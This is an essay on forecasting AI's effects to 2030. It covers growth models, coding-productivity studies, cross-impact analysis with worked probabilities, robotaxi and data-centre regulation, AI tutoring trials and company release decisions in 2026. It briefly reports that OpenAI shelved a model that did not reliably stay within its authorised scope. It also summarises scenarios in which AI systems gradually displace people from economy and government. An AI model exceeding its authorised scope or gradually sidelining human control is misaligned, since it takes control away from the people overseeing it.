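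The publisher is the Anthropic Institute, an arm of Anthropic. The team used Claude as a research and writing assistant, and the starting figure for the tasks AI affects comes from Claude's users. Anthropic has an interest in how important people think AI will be and in what governments do about it. It plans to use the model to inform its policy proposals, according to its public guide to the results, *What will our economic future look like?* These interests don't make the arithmetic wrong. The equations are public and anyone can enter other numbers, so the choice of inputs deserves the most scrutiny.

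Outside economists, including Acemoglu, commented on a draft, though Anthropic didn't ask them to endorse it. Some still thought the extreme case was closer to a thought experiment than a scenario, while others thought the modest case understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. That last objection is important because cognitive employment falls in every case.

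### Growth that feeds on itself

The 15% growth in the extreme case follows from inputs that Korinek and colleagues fixed in advance. In their model, a richer economy spends more on research, but that research doesn't make AI more capable or speed up its use. The research adds only 0.6% to the stock of ideas by 2030, even in the extreme case. They regard this as a likely lower bound, because gains from AI improving AI can enter the model only through the assumed gain per task.

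Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models AI progress, investment and economic output together. AI progress depends on computing power, and investment responds to conditions in the model instead of following a set path. Higher output can therefore pay for more computing power, which lets AI automate more tasks and raise output again. Adjustment costs in the model make it expensive to expand investment very quickly. The results depend on the parameters users choose.

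Economists call growth explosive when the growth rate itself keeps rising. In *Transformative AI*, a lecture at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) names two sources of faster growth: machines that reproduce themselves and machines that improve themselves. Explosive growth takes both, as an example with invented numbers shows. An economy invests a quarter of its output, 5% of its machines wear out each year, and every $100 of machines produces $30 of output a year. If machines can do all the work, including building more machines, the stock of machines and output both grow at a constant 0.25 × 30 − 5 = 2.5% a year.

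That growth is steady, not explosive. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 0.25 × 60 − 5 = 10% a year, and another doubling raises it to 25%. If machines also do the research that leads to these improvements, a larger economy reaches the next doubling sooner, and growth speeds up on its own.

The result changes if the economy still needs people for some of the work. The number of workers can't grow as fast as the number of machines, so each extra machine eventually adds less. A doubling of technology then raises output, but growth later returns to its old rate. Explosive growth therefore depends most on the assumption that machines can replace human labour in nearly everything, including research and the production of more machines. Calling AI "very capable" doesn't settle this, because a system could write excellent research papers while people still had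 to build the laboratories.

Complementary tasks limit how far such growth can go, but they don't rule out a rapid burst. If tasks that account for a tenth of all spending stayed as they were, output could still grow tenfold under the formula above before it hit the limit. That would take more than sixteen years even at 15% growth a year. Limits on chips, power and money would probably constrain growth sooner.

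### From more code to more software

All of these models require an estimate of the gain per task, which is easiest to get for software development because programmers leave detailed records. In controlled experiments, programmers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but in one field study, experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a single software company for more than two years. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within twelve months, and the company reached it in the tenth month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to compare the change in each developer's output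 after starting to use AI with the trend among colleagues whose use hadn't changed.

Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, approaching double after about nine months. A forecaster who measured only the first month's gain would have missed most of the increase. This gives some support to letting the gain per task rise over time, as Korinek and colleagues do in their two larger cases. The extra pull requests were larger than earlier ones and contained more new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the increase.

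The company that He and colleagues studied paid for the latest tools and didn't limit their use, so the researchers treat their results as closer to an upper bound than an average. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which makes the size of the effect uncertain. The gain was largest in newer code and barely present in old code, so a bank whose systems date from the 1980s may benefit little.

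The number of pull requests each reviewer handled also doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the work than human review, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved code without comment. Developers had to undo changes no more often than before, so there is no sign yet that quality fell. Still, a count of merged pull requests doesn't reflect any harm from weaker review, and it becomes a less reliable measure of productivity once managers make it the target.

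Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised developers' coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%. Stages of the work that AI doesn't speed up could produce a gap of this size. Suppose that coding takes 36% of the hours behind a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, design and approval take as long as before. The hours per release fall to 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64 = 0.77 of their old level, which allows 30% more releases.

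A forecaster can apply the 180% gain in coding to the share of the economy spent on coding, or the 30% gain in releases to the share spent on producing software as a whole. Applying 180% to the larger share would assume that testing and approval had also become 2.8 times as fast. Even the 30% figure could overstate the benefit, because the extra programs may be less useful than the earlier ones.

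## Allowing for governments, institutions and public reaction

The curve that puts AI use at 52% of US firms at the end of 2030 comes from two readings eight months apart. During those months, no general federal law restricted how firms could use AI. Extending the curve to 2030 assumes that there will still be no such law, and that customers, employees and courts will keep responding to AI much as they did in early 2026.

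The curve already allows for some resistance. A few firms in the survey had presumably put off a chatbot because staff objected or a lawyer advised against it, and the 22% reflects those delays. Subtracting more for that resistance would count it twice, so any adjustment should cover only changes in how people and institutions respond.

Some scenarios deliberately leave out government responses. The Government Office for Science assumed no intervention by the UK government in any of its five scenarios for 2030, so that officials could test policies against them. That assumption makes sense for officials comparing policies, but a forecaster has to estimate which policies they will adopt.

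### The "social singularity"

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that many accounts of AI's future wrongly take present attitudes for granted. He examines two from 2025 in which people lose control gradually. In Kasirzadeh's account, harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, AI systems displace people from the economy, culture and government until institutions no longer serve human interests. Jedlička objects that both accounts include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that limits it, so society slides towards catastrophe without much opposition.

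Jedlička instead distinguishes two events. A *technological singularity* is a supposed threshold in AI development beyond which the world changes abruptly. A *social singularity* happens when people expect that threshold and react strongly enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. The social singularity could therefore come before the technological one, or even prevent it. Jedlička compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect the bank to fail withdraw their money and so cause the failure. With AI, expectations could also prevent the expected outcome, if fear of a powerful system led a government to ban it.

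He argues persuasively that organised opposition is likely. American screenwriters have already gone on strike partly over AI, and he points out that the skilled professionals whom AI may displace could be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. But he accepts that the English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812 had little lasting direct effect. Even opposition that is almost certain can have little effect on how many firms use a technology, so a forecaster needs evidence of how large that effect will be.

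Jedlička acknowledges that he has not turned his mechanisms into a procedure for building scenarios. Most of the mechanisms could still be measured, at least roughly. The measures in the table are suggestions.

| Mechanism | Possible measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| People act on what they believe about AI | Surveys that ask separately about job losses people expect and ones they have seen | Beliefs and experience often change together |
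| Supporters and opponents organise | Strikes, protests, local votes and lobbying budgets | A count doesn't reveal which campaigns changed a decision |
| Early choices become hard to reverse | Share of firms that switch AI supplier each year | Firms may stay because they are satisfied |
| Countries adopt at different speeds | The same survey question in several countries | Official surveys rarely share their wording |
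| People grow attached to AI systems, or resist them as a threat to their freedom | Time spent with AI companions, and how often people refuse AI when they have a choice | Effects on children may take decades to appear |

The social singularity is harder to measure. Jedlička requires more than protest or regulatory delay, but does not say how strong a reaction must be to count. He also allows that the reaction might stop AI's advance, fail to stop it, or strengthen the existing order if governments suppress it. Because the theory fits all of these outcomes, it can help forecasters list possible futures but not judge which are more likely.

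A forecaster could instead ask a narrower question, such as whether any G7 government will, by the end of 2028, ban a class of AI systems because of abilities that no released system has yet shown. Such a ban would be good evidence that expectation alone can redirect events. If there is no ban by then, a reaction could still come later, which is one reason to ask the question again with a new date.

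### Cross-impact analysis, step by step

*Cross-impact analysis* estimates how one event changes the probability of others. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed it in 1966 and first used it in a game called *Future*, which Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. Each card described an event and its probability. Players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to see how the chances of other events had changed.

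**A cross-impact study needs a list of events.** Gordon (1994) reports in *Cross-Impact Method* that most studies include between 10 and 40. The running example needs only two, both invented. The first is a serious AI incident in the United States, meaning one that causes at least 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage before 2030. The second is a restrictive law, meaning a federal law that requires firms to get outside approval before they use AI in decisions about customers or staff. The law has to take effect early enough to influence the Census reading at the end of 2030.

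The forecaster estimates the probability of each event alone, but "alone" is ambiguous. An expert might estimate the law's chances assuming that no incident happens, or might give an overall figure that already allows for the possibility of one. Suppose the forecaster gives overall figures, initially 0.30 for the incident and 0.15 for the law.

The forecaster now estimates the probability of each event given the others, and judges that the law has a probability of 0.50 after an incident and 0.10 without one.

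**Check that the answers agree.** The two conditional estimates imply an overall probability for the law:

P(law) = P(incident) × P(law after an incident) + P(no incident) × P(law without one)

P(law) = 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 0.22

This contradicts the first guess of 0.15. If the law's overall probability were 0.15, the chance of an incident followed by a law would account for all of it, leaving no chance of a law without an incident. Gordon lets the participants decide which answer to change, and thinks that what they learn in doing so is one of the method's main benefits. Here the forecaster keeps the conditional estimates and raises the law's overall probability to 0.22.

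Roponen and Salo, in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, express the link as a multiplier. An incident makes the law 0.50 ÷ 0.22, or about 2.3, times as likely. The same multiplier must also apply in reverse, so learning that the law had passed would raise the probability of an incident from 0.30 to about 0.68. If the forecaster thinks that restrictive laws would usually pass without any incident, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Roponen and Salo note that no expert finds it easy to give fully consistent estimates.

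**Computing the results.** Two events can be worked out by hand. For more, Gordon's program picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, and adjusts the odds of the rest. Once it has decided every event, it repeats the process many times and counts how often each event occurred. The result depends on the starting values. If the program started from 0.10 for the law and tested the law first in half the runs, it would report about 0.16, because those runs would miss the effect of an incident. If it starts from 0.22 and also lowers the law's odds when no incident happens, it gives 0.22 in either order.

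Assume, again for illustration, that the law would lower the share of firms using AI at the end of 2030 by ten points. With the 70% ceiling, the four possible combinations are:

| Incident by 2030 | Restrictive law | Probability | Share of firms at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.15 | 42% |
| Yes | No | 0.15 | 52% |
| No | Yes | 0.07 | 42% |
| No | No | 0.63 | 52% |

The average is 49.8%, about two points below the original projection, but it matches none of the four rows. The most likely result is still 52%, because no law passes in 78% of cases. The table is also simplified. An incident could frighten firms away from AI even without a law, and a law that settled who pays for mistakes could encourage cautious firms to adopt it.

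Changing one estimate at a time shows which ones deserve the most work. Adding 0.10 to the probability of an incident raises the overall probability of a law to 0.26. Adding 0.10 to the probability of a law after an incident raises it to 0.25, and adding 0.10 to the probability of a law without an incident raises it to 0.29. The last estimate matters most because there is a 70% chance that no incident happens.

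### Limits of the method

Ten events require 90 conditional estimates and forty require 1,560, by which point Gordon thinks the experts may well have stopped paying attention. The method also covers only pairs of events. An incident and a recession together might make a law much less likely than you would expect from the effect of each alone, if Congress was afraid of raising firms' costs. Gordon also says it is unproved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than overall ones.

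A conditional probability doesn't establish a cause, either. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes cross-impact analysis as a way to find correlations, and recommends other techniques for mapping causes. Rapid progress in AI could make both an incident and a law more likely. In that case, preventing the incident would reduce the probability of the law by less than the difference between 0.50 and 0.10.

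Some versions of the method don't use probabilities. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses one called cross-impact balances, in which a panel scores how strongly each state of one factor favours or hinders each state of another. A scenario is consistent if every factor is in its highest-scoring state, given all the others. This helps discard futures that contradict themselves, but a consistent scenario can still be very unlikely. Simulated experts don't get tired, which helps with large tables of scores, but if the same AI model plays all of them, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

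### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis offer some evidence of how accidents and permits affect deployment. In 2017 General Motors planned to launch a large service in 2019, and in April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither company met its date.

General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 one of its cars hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Cruise's rival Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and continued to operate in San Francisco.

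The accident therefore helped to end one company's service without making the technology illegal. This is a single case, and the state's reaction depended partly on how Cruise behaved afterwards, but it is a reason to make separate forecasts for one supplier and for the whole technology. For example, if a bank had to withdraw its chatbot after a scandal, its customers might soon be using another company's.

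According to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), Waymo's service was open to the public in 14 cities by early September 2026. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October the company began adding nearly 250 square miles to its coverage in five areas. A forecaster who trusted the promises of 2019 would have expected driverless taxis years too early, and one who concluded from the end of Cruise that the idea had failed would have missed Waymo's expansion.

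Growth has been uneven even where driverless cars are legal. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, counts 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But rides in the whole third quarter fell by 3% from the second. Waymo had halted freeway driving for more than two months, until the end of July, and Hubbard calculates that weekly rides in July and August were about 9% below June's. They then rose by about 24% in September, so a forecast that extended the summer's decline would soon have been wrong.

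Waymo also received permission to operate in new areas well before it offered service there. In mid-August California approved an expansion to 18 counties, and the area covered by Waymo's reports more than tripled. But weekly rides in September were only 8% above their April peak. Waymo said it would expand gradually, so the approved area is a poor estimate of where people can hail a car.

Costs are another limit. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their third-quarter miles without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. If every mile costs the same, the cost of each passenger mile rose by about 13%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that cars were driving empty to prepare for new areas, and the second cause would fade as those areas opened. Remote help from staff, which the cars needed about four times per hundred rides, adds to the cost.

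Waymo's reported collisions fell from 291 to 201 over the same period. The latest figure equals 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which California has published comparable data. The count includes any contact, however minor. Fewer collisions should make it easier to keep permits, but a single shocking accident can influence regulators more than a low average collision rate.

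Most firms that use AI don't need a permit to do so, so these delays have little bearing on the Census share.

### Pressure in both directions in 2026

The probability of a law without an incident had the largest effect on the 0.22, and government actions during 2026 give some evidence about that probability. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators to audit all data centres seeking to join the state's main power grid and to approve no more connections until the audit was finished. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that large users had requested 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and that about 90% of the requests came from data centres. In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres.

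Abbott had earlier welcomed the industry. The order followed residents' worries about water, electricity bills and noise, rather than an AI disaster. The pause also gave regulators information they had failed to get earlier. Jacobs notes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had answered an earlier survey about their water and power use. After the pause, grid officials received replies from 93% of 465 projects, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

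Much of the requested demand may never exist. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator placed 66 gigawatts in its top tier in September and excluded 302 gigawatts from its first study. The state's chief utility regulator had said in June that much of the load would not come to Texas. Abbott was reacting partly to data centres that nobody had built. This is a modest example of the effect Jedlička describes, although the voters were thinking about their water supply rather than a singularity. Walton (2026), in *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, reports that the pause may now change the grid operator's long-term demand forecast.

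The state has since relaxed only some of its restrictions. Regulators were issuing environmental permits again by 16 November, but the National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. Regulators plan to discuss the audit on 17 December. Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa on 3 November, and she takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium until lawmakers write stricter rules.

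A pause in Texas has little direct effect on the share of US firms using AI, because an office in Dallas can use a model that runs in Virginia. A series of such pauses could make computing scarcer and more expensive everywhere, and New York already has a statewide moratorium on data centres. The Texas order exempts data centres with their own power supply, so some developers will probably build power plants instead of waiting.

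European legislators moved mostly the other way. A package of amendments that took effect in July postponed duties on high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. A forecaster who scored the package only as "looser" or "stricter" would miss one of these changes.

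American states and the federal government also take different approaches. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates developers of the most advanced models (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It places no new duties on a restaurant that buys AI software. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, so no court can enforce it, though companies may keep to it or hold back systems for reasons of their own.

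None of these actions is a restrictive law like the one in the example, and the federal government's preference for a voluntary accord supports a low figure such as 0.10. But the 2028 presidential election falls well before the forecast ends, and Texas moved from welcoming data centres to blocking them without any serious accident. A forecaster could reasonably choose 0.20, which would raise the law's overall probability to 0.29 and lower the average share of firms using AI by less than one percentage point.

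### When a simulation adds something

A table of conditional probabilities suits events that either happen or don't. A *system-dynamics model* is more useful when quantities affect one another after delays. New data centres might raise electricity bills, higher bills might lead a state to stop approving them, and lower demand might then bring bills down enough for building to resume. A single probability for "the state pauses data centres" can't represent that cycle. Forecasters can combine the two methods, as John Stover did in a 1975 simulation of Uruguay's economy that Gordon mentions.

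An *agent-based model* simulates many separate people or firms, each with its own rule for reacting to the others. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple example of why these individual rules can matter. In a crowd of 100 people, the first will protest alone, the second will join one other person, the third will join two, and so on, so all 100 end up protesting. If the second person instead waits for two others, only the first person protests, though the two crowds are almost identical. An expert who knew only the average willingness to protest could not tell the crowds apart.

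Both kinds of model need evidence about how people and firms respond, and little of that evidence exists for AI. A simulation of a million firms with invented rules may be no more accurate than the four-row table, and its mistakes are much harder to find.

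## How far outcomes depend on design and deployment choices

Any account of how people and firms will respond to AI includes an assumption about how much choice they have. If competition leaves them very little, a forecaster can predict most outcomes from costs and incentives. If they have a lot, the forecaster also has to predict particular decisions, such as which product a school will buy or whether a company will release a model. Historians of technology argued about how much choice people have long before anyone applied the question to AI.

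### The case that competition decides

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argues in its 2025 essay "The future of AI is already written" that full automation will come whether people choose to build agents that do entire jobs or tools that help workers do them. The essay compares humanity to a stream that people can slow but can't stop from reaching the valley floor. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago reads the essay as saying that nobody can beat the automators, so people might as well join them. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose writer mostly agrees that technology shapes society, objects that Mechanize argues at length for inevitability but gives only a paragraph and a half, without evidence, to its claim that the result will be good.

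Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in 2015 that could make history look predetermined, and he explained it again in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Nobody has to use a new technology just because it exists, but once one group gains an advantage from it, rival groups have to adopt it too or lose money, territory or customers to that group.

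Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for more than two centuries, brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was lost. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships. Japan then modernised within a few decades. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that the sea had protected Japan from invasion, and that a country on the Asian steppe could not have gone without guns for nearly as long. *Technological Change and the International System* argues that competition between states makes leaders more willing to pass policies that speed up adoption.

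Dafoe also noticed that scholars who study individual decisions usually conclude that people shape technology, while those who study centuries usually conclude that technology shapes people. He thinks both can be right at their own scale, just as wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides. Similarly, a forecaster can use costs and competition to predict AI deployment across a million firms better than at one bank, where a new chief executive might cancel it.

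### The case that people decide

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on a thousand years of history to argue that new technology doesn't automatically make most people better off, and that whether it does depends on who has the power to choose how to use it.

In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a similar argument about AI. Systems that imitate people tend to replace them and weaken their bargaining power, while systems that let people do new things leave them with more bargaining power. He thinks developers, managers and governments all have too much incentive to favour imitation, partly because the United States taxes labour more heavily than capital.

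Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, also think outcomes depend heavily on human decisions. According to *Lab vs. Life*, they predict that people will keep supervising AI systems, mainly because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to make business sense. But they expect firms to be constantly tempted to let the systems handle larger tasks from start to finish, and they want regulation to help firms resist.

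Brynjolfsson and Mechanize agree that incentives now favour automation but disagree about whether anyone can change them. A government could tax labour less, for example, but Mechanize would expect firms elsewhere to automate anyway and win the customers. Kulveit, an AI researcher, replies that humanity is badly coordinated today but could become better at choosing which technologies to develop. This is a reasonable objection to a claim about the next century, but a weaker reason to expect much coordination by 2030, because governments and companies would have to start very soon.

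### Whether, when, in what form and for whom

Calling a technology inevitable usually means only that somebody will eventually build and use it. It doesn't tell us when the technology will come, what form it will take or who will benefit. Japan took about two hundred years to return to guns. Even if people can only delay full automation, as Mechanize believes, a ten-year delay would be enough to make a forecast for 2030 wrong.

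The form a technology takes can also vary for decades. Dafoe cites the historian Thomas Hughes, who thought Britain's reliance on small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy. This arrangement lasted until around the Second World War, when its costs became excessive and Britain moved towards a national grid. A forecaster in 1920 who correctly predicted the spread of electricity could still have been wrong about who would control it.

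Early choices can also restrict later ones, an effect called *path dependence*. Once Americans had built spread-out cities around the car, dense, walkable centres became hard to create. Dafoe suspects that many claims of path dependence are exaggerated. He thinks the technology that won was usually the cheaper one, though people sometimes say that electric cars or wind power could have succeeded much earlier with more investment. In AI, some of the main ideas behind neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. He argues that somebody would soon have found those ideas anyway once computing was cheap.

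Even so, path dependence that disappears over twenty years can matter a great deal over four. Suppose the imaginary bank spends $5 million a year on the AI system it chose in 2026. A rival system would do the same work for $4 million a year, but switching would cost $6 million, which would take six years to recover. A bank that plans only as far as 2030 will keep its current system. If the rival's price falls to $2 million a year, the bank would recover the switching cost in two years and will probably switch. A forecaster can therefore estimate how long an early choice will last by comparing the cost of switching with the yearly saving.

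Some people hope to steer technology by developing safer inventions sooner. Dafoe's example is the seat belt, which somebody could have invented before the car. He thinks the idea is important but doubts that it is easy to carry out, because it requires finding two workable paths, at least one of them neglected, and foreseeing where each will lead. Drago thinks people can do this. Both conditions are easier to meet when choosing between two versions of one product, since both versions already work and an experiment can compare their effects within weeks.

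### One AI model, two kinds of tutor

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) made this kind of comparison with nearly a thousand school pupils. According to PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute maths sessions. Pupils worked through practice problems and then took an exam without notes or AI.

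The researchers randomly assigned pupils to three groups, all of which could use the textbook and course notes during practice. One group had nothing else. Another also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT's. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, but had instructions, written with input from teachers, to give hints without revealing the answer.

The results below are relative to pupils without AI. The last two columns show what the percentages would mean if pupils without AI averaged 30 out of 100 both times, a figure invented for illustration.

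| Help during practice | Practice score | Later exam without AI | Practice, example | Exam, example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | – | – | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | 68 | 30 |

Bastani and colleagues found that pupils used GPT Base as a crutch and then did worse on their own. GPT Tutor removed most of the harm, but KQED reports that its users did no better on the exam than pupils who had practised without AI, even though it had more than doubled their practice scores. A forecaster who judged learning by practice scores would have expected GPT Base to help pupils learn, when it actually harmed their learning.

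An adoption survey would have missed the difference as well, because every pupil in both AI groups counted as a user. Asking the pupils would not have helped much either, because those who used AI, including the strongest students, overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

The trial covered one school and one subject, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The two tutors also differed in several instructions, so we can't tell which one made the difference. But the trial does show that two products built on the same model can have very different effects on people who use them for the same task.

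An ordinary chatbot can help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, asked undergraduates to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a fixed time, with or without AI. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and kept a smaller advantage a week later. The advantage lasted among those who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. Some of that difference may arise because students who ask to be taught are keener to learn.

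Other trials suggest that support from teachers matters too. Gallegos ran a field experiment with AI assistants designed for particular university courses, and concluded that students gained more from guidance on how to use an assistant than from having one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in UK secondary schools, in which a human tutor checked every message that the AI model LearnLM drafted. Pupils with this supervised AI did at least as well as those with a human tutor. A school that can't afford someone to check the messages may not get the same result.

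A forecast of how AI will affect learning must also account for which of these designs pupils will use. A school can buy a carefully designed tutor, but a pupil with homework due in the morning can still open a free chatbot. FutureEd notes that Anthropic found many college students apparently using AI to obtain answers. It also discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer-reviewed, which suggests that pupils are skipping the mental work that leads to learning. The incentive to save time could therefore lead pupils to bypass the school's tutor. Schools can change that incentive to some extent, for example by giving more weight to exams taken without AI.

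### Release decisions in 2026

AI companies face much more direct competition than schools do. Three decisions they made in 2026 provide some evidence of how much freedom this competition leaves them.

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after naming it the company's first model at the "Critical" level of cyber risk. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), said that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

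So a company under heavy competition could still decide who got which abilities. But most customers don't need advanced hacking abilities, so the restriction may have cost OpenAI little revenue. It also planned to sell the rest of the product almost immediately. Competition could have determined the release date even though OpenAI chose the restrictions.

Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The decision is evidence against the idea that competition always forces a company to release what it has built. However, ordinary commercial caution might have led to the same decision, because a model that goes beyond its instructions is also a poor product and a legal risk, and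 OpenAI already had Astra to sell. A company holding back a model that customers wanted while rivals were selling something equivalent would be stronger evidence.

Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so the new policy explicitly makes a pause depend on competition.

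But a company that drops a promise may still avoid doing what the promise forbade. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the pledge under pressure. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, even though it had already dropped the pledge. A forecaster should keep separate records of what companies promise and what they do.

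One company's restraint also has less effect if its customers can go elsewhere. Suppose, for illustration, that three companies could each sell the same capability by the end of 2028, and that each has a 30% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody sells it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. If one accident or one agreement would make all three hold back, the chance could be as high as 30%. A forecaster should therefore ask whether companies decide independently. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the industry coordinate its pace, and ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive agreed. Agreeing in public is easy, so it raises the probability of coordinated delay only a little until the companies act on it.

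### An event, a branch or a fixed assumption

A forecaster can treat a decision as an event and give it a probability, treat it as a branch and make a separate forecast for each option, or treat it as fixed and make a single forecast. The right choice depends on who will use the forecast.

An imaginary education ministry will decide in 2027 whether to buy an AI tutor for every secondary school. If it doesn't, pupils will keep using free chatbots. Suppose that 10% of new university students will need extra maths teaching in 2030 if the ministry buys the tutor, and 16% if it doesn't. Suppose also that a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the ministry will buy it.

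| Reader | Treatment of the ministry's decision | Forecast of students who need extra maths |
|---|---|---|
| A university planning its 2030 budget | An event with a probability of 0.6 | 60% chance of 10%, 40% chance of 16% |
| The ministry | A branch | 10% if it buys the tutor, 16% if it doesn't |
| A company that will train teachers if the ministry buys | Fixed: the ministry buys | 10% |

The university can't influence the ministry, so it needs to know how likely each outcome is. If it wants one number for its budget, the weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 16 = 12.4%. The training company will have work only if the ministry buys the tutor, so it can ignore the other outcome when planning that work. It would still need the 60% probability to decide whether to hire trainers in advance.

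The average could mislead the ministry. Suppose an adviser tells the minister to expect 12.4%, and the minister finds this tolerable and cancels the purchase. The share then rises to 16%. The adviser's figure assumed a 60% chance that the ministry would buy the tutor, but the minister used it as a reason not to buy. The adviser also needed to tell the minister that the ministry's decision would change the result by six points, which the average didn't show.

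Sarma and colleagues make the same complaint about AI forecasts in general. They think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because they can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They recommend forecasts conditional on what governments and investors do.

Such forecasts have to estimate the effect of the decision itself. Ministries may be more likely to buy an AI tutor when their pupils are already struggling, so countries that bought one could have worse results than countries that didn't, even if the tutor helps. Randomised trials such as the one in Turkey avoid this problem, but they may not cover the country or product being forecast.

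Readers should still assign probabilities to everything except their own decision. The ministry still has to know how likely pupils are to use the tutor if it is bought, and whether the supplier might raise the price. The distinction also helps when reading other people's forecasts. *Lab vs. Life* points out that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, doesn't endorse the decisions it predicts, whereas the slower future in Narayanan and Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" depends partly on decisions they recommend. A regulator who relaxed safety rules because that paper predicts cautious adoption would remove one of the reasons for the prediction.

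### Forecasts that affect the outcome

A published forecast can change the events it describes, as expectations do in Jedlička's bank run. This effect is called *reflexivity*, and Sarma and colleagues include it among the limitations of current methods for forecasting AI. A forecast of rapid progress may attract the funding that makes it happen, while a ministry that sees a forecast of falling maths scores may act to prevent the fall.

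A simple formula shows what this does to accuracy. Suppose now that the ministry sets its spending on maths teaching after reading a published forecast. Without extra spending, 16% of new university students would need help. For each point by which the forecast exceeds 10%, the ministry spends enough to lower the actual share by half a point:

R = 16 − 0.5 × (F − 10)

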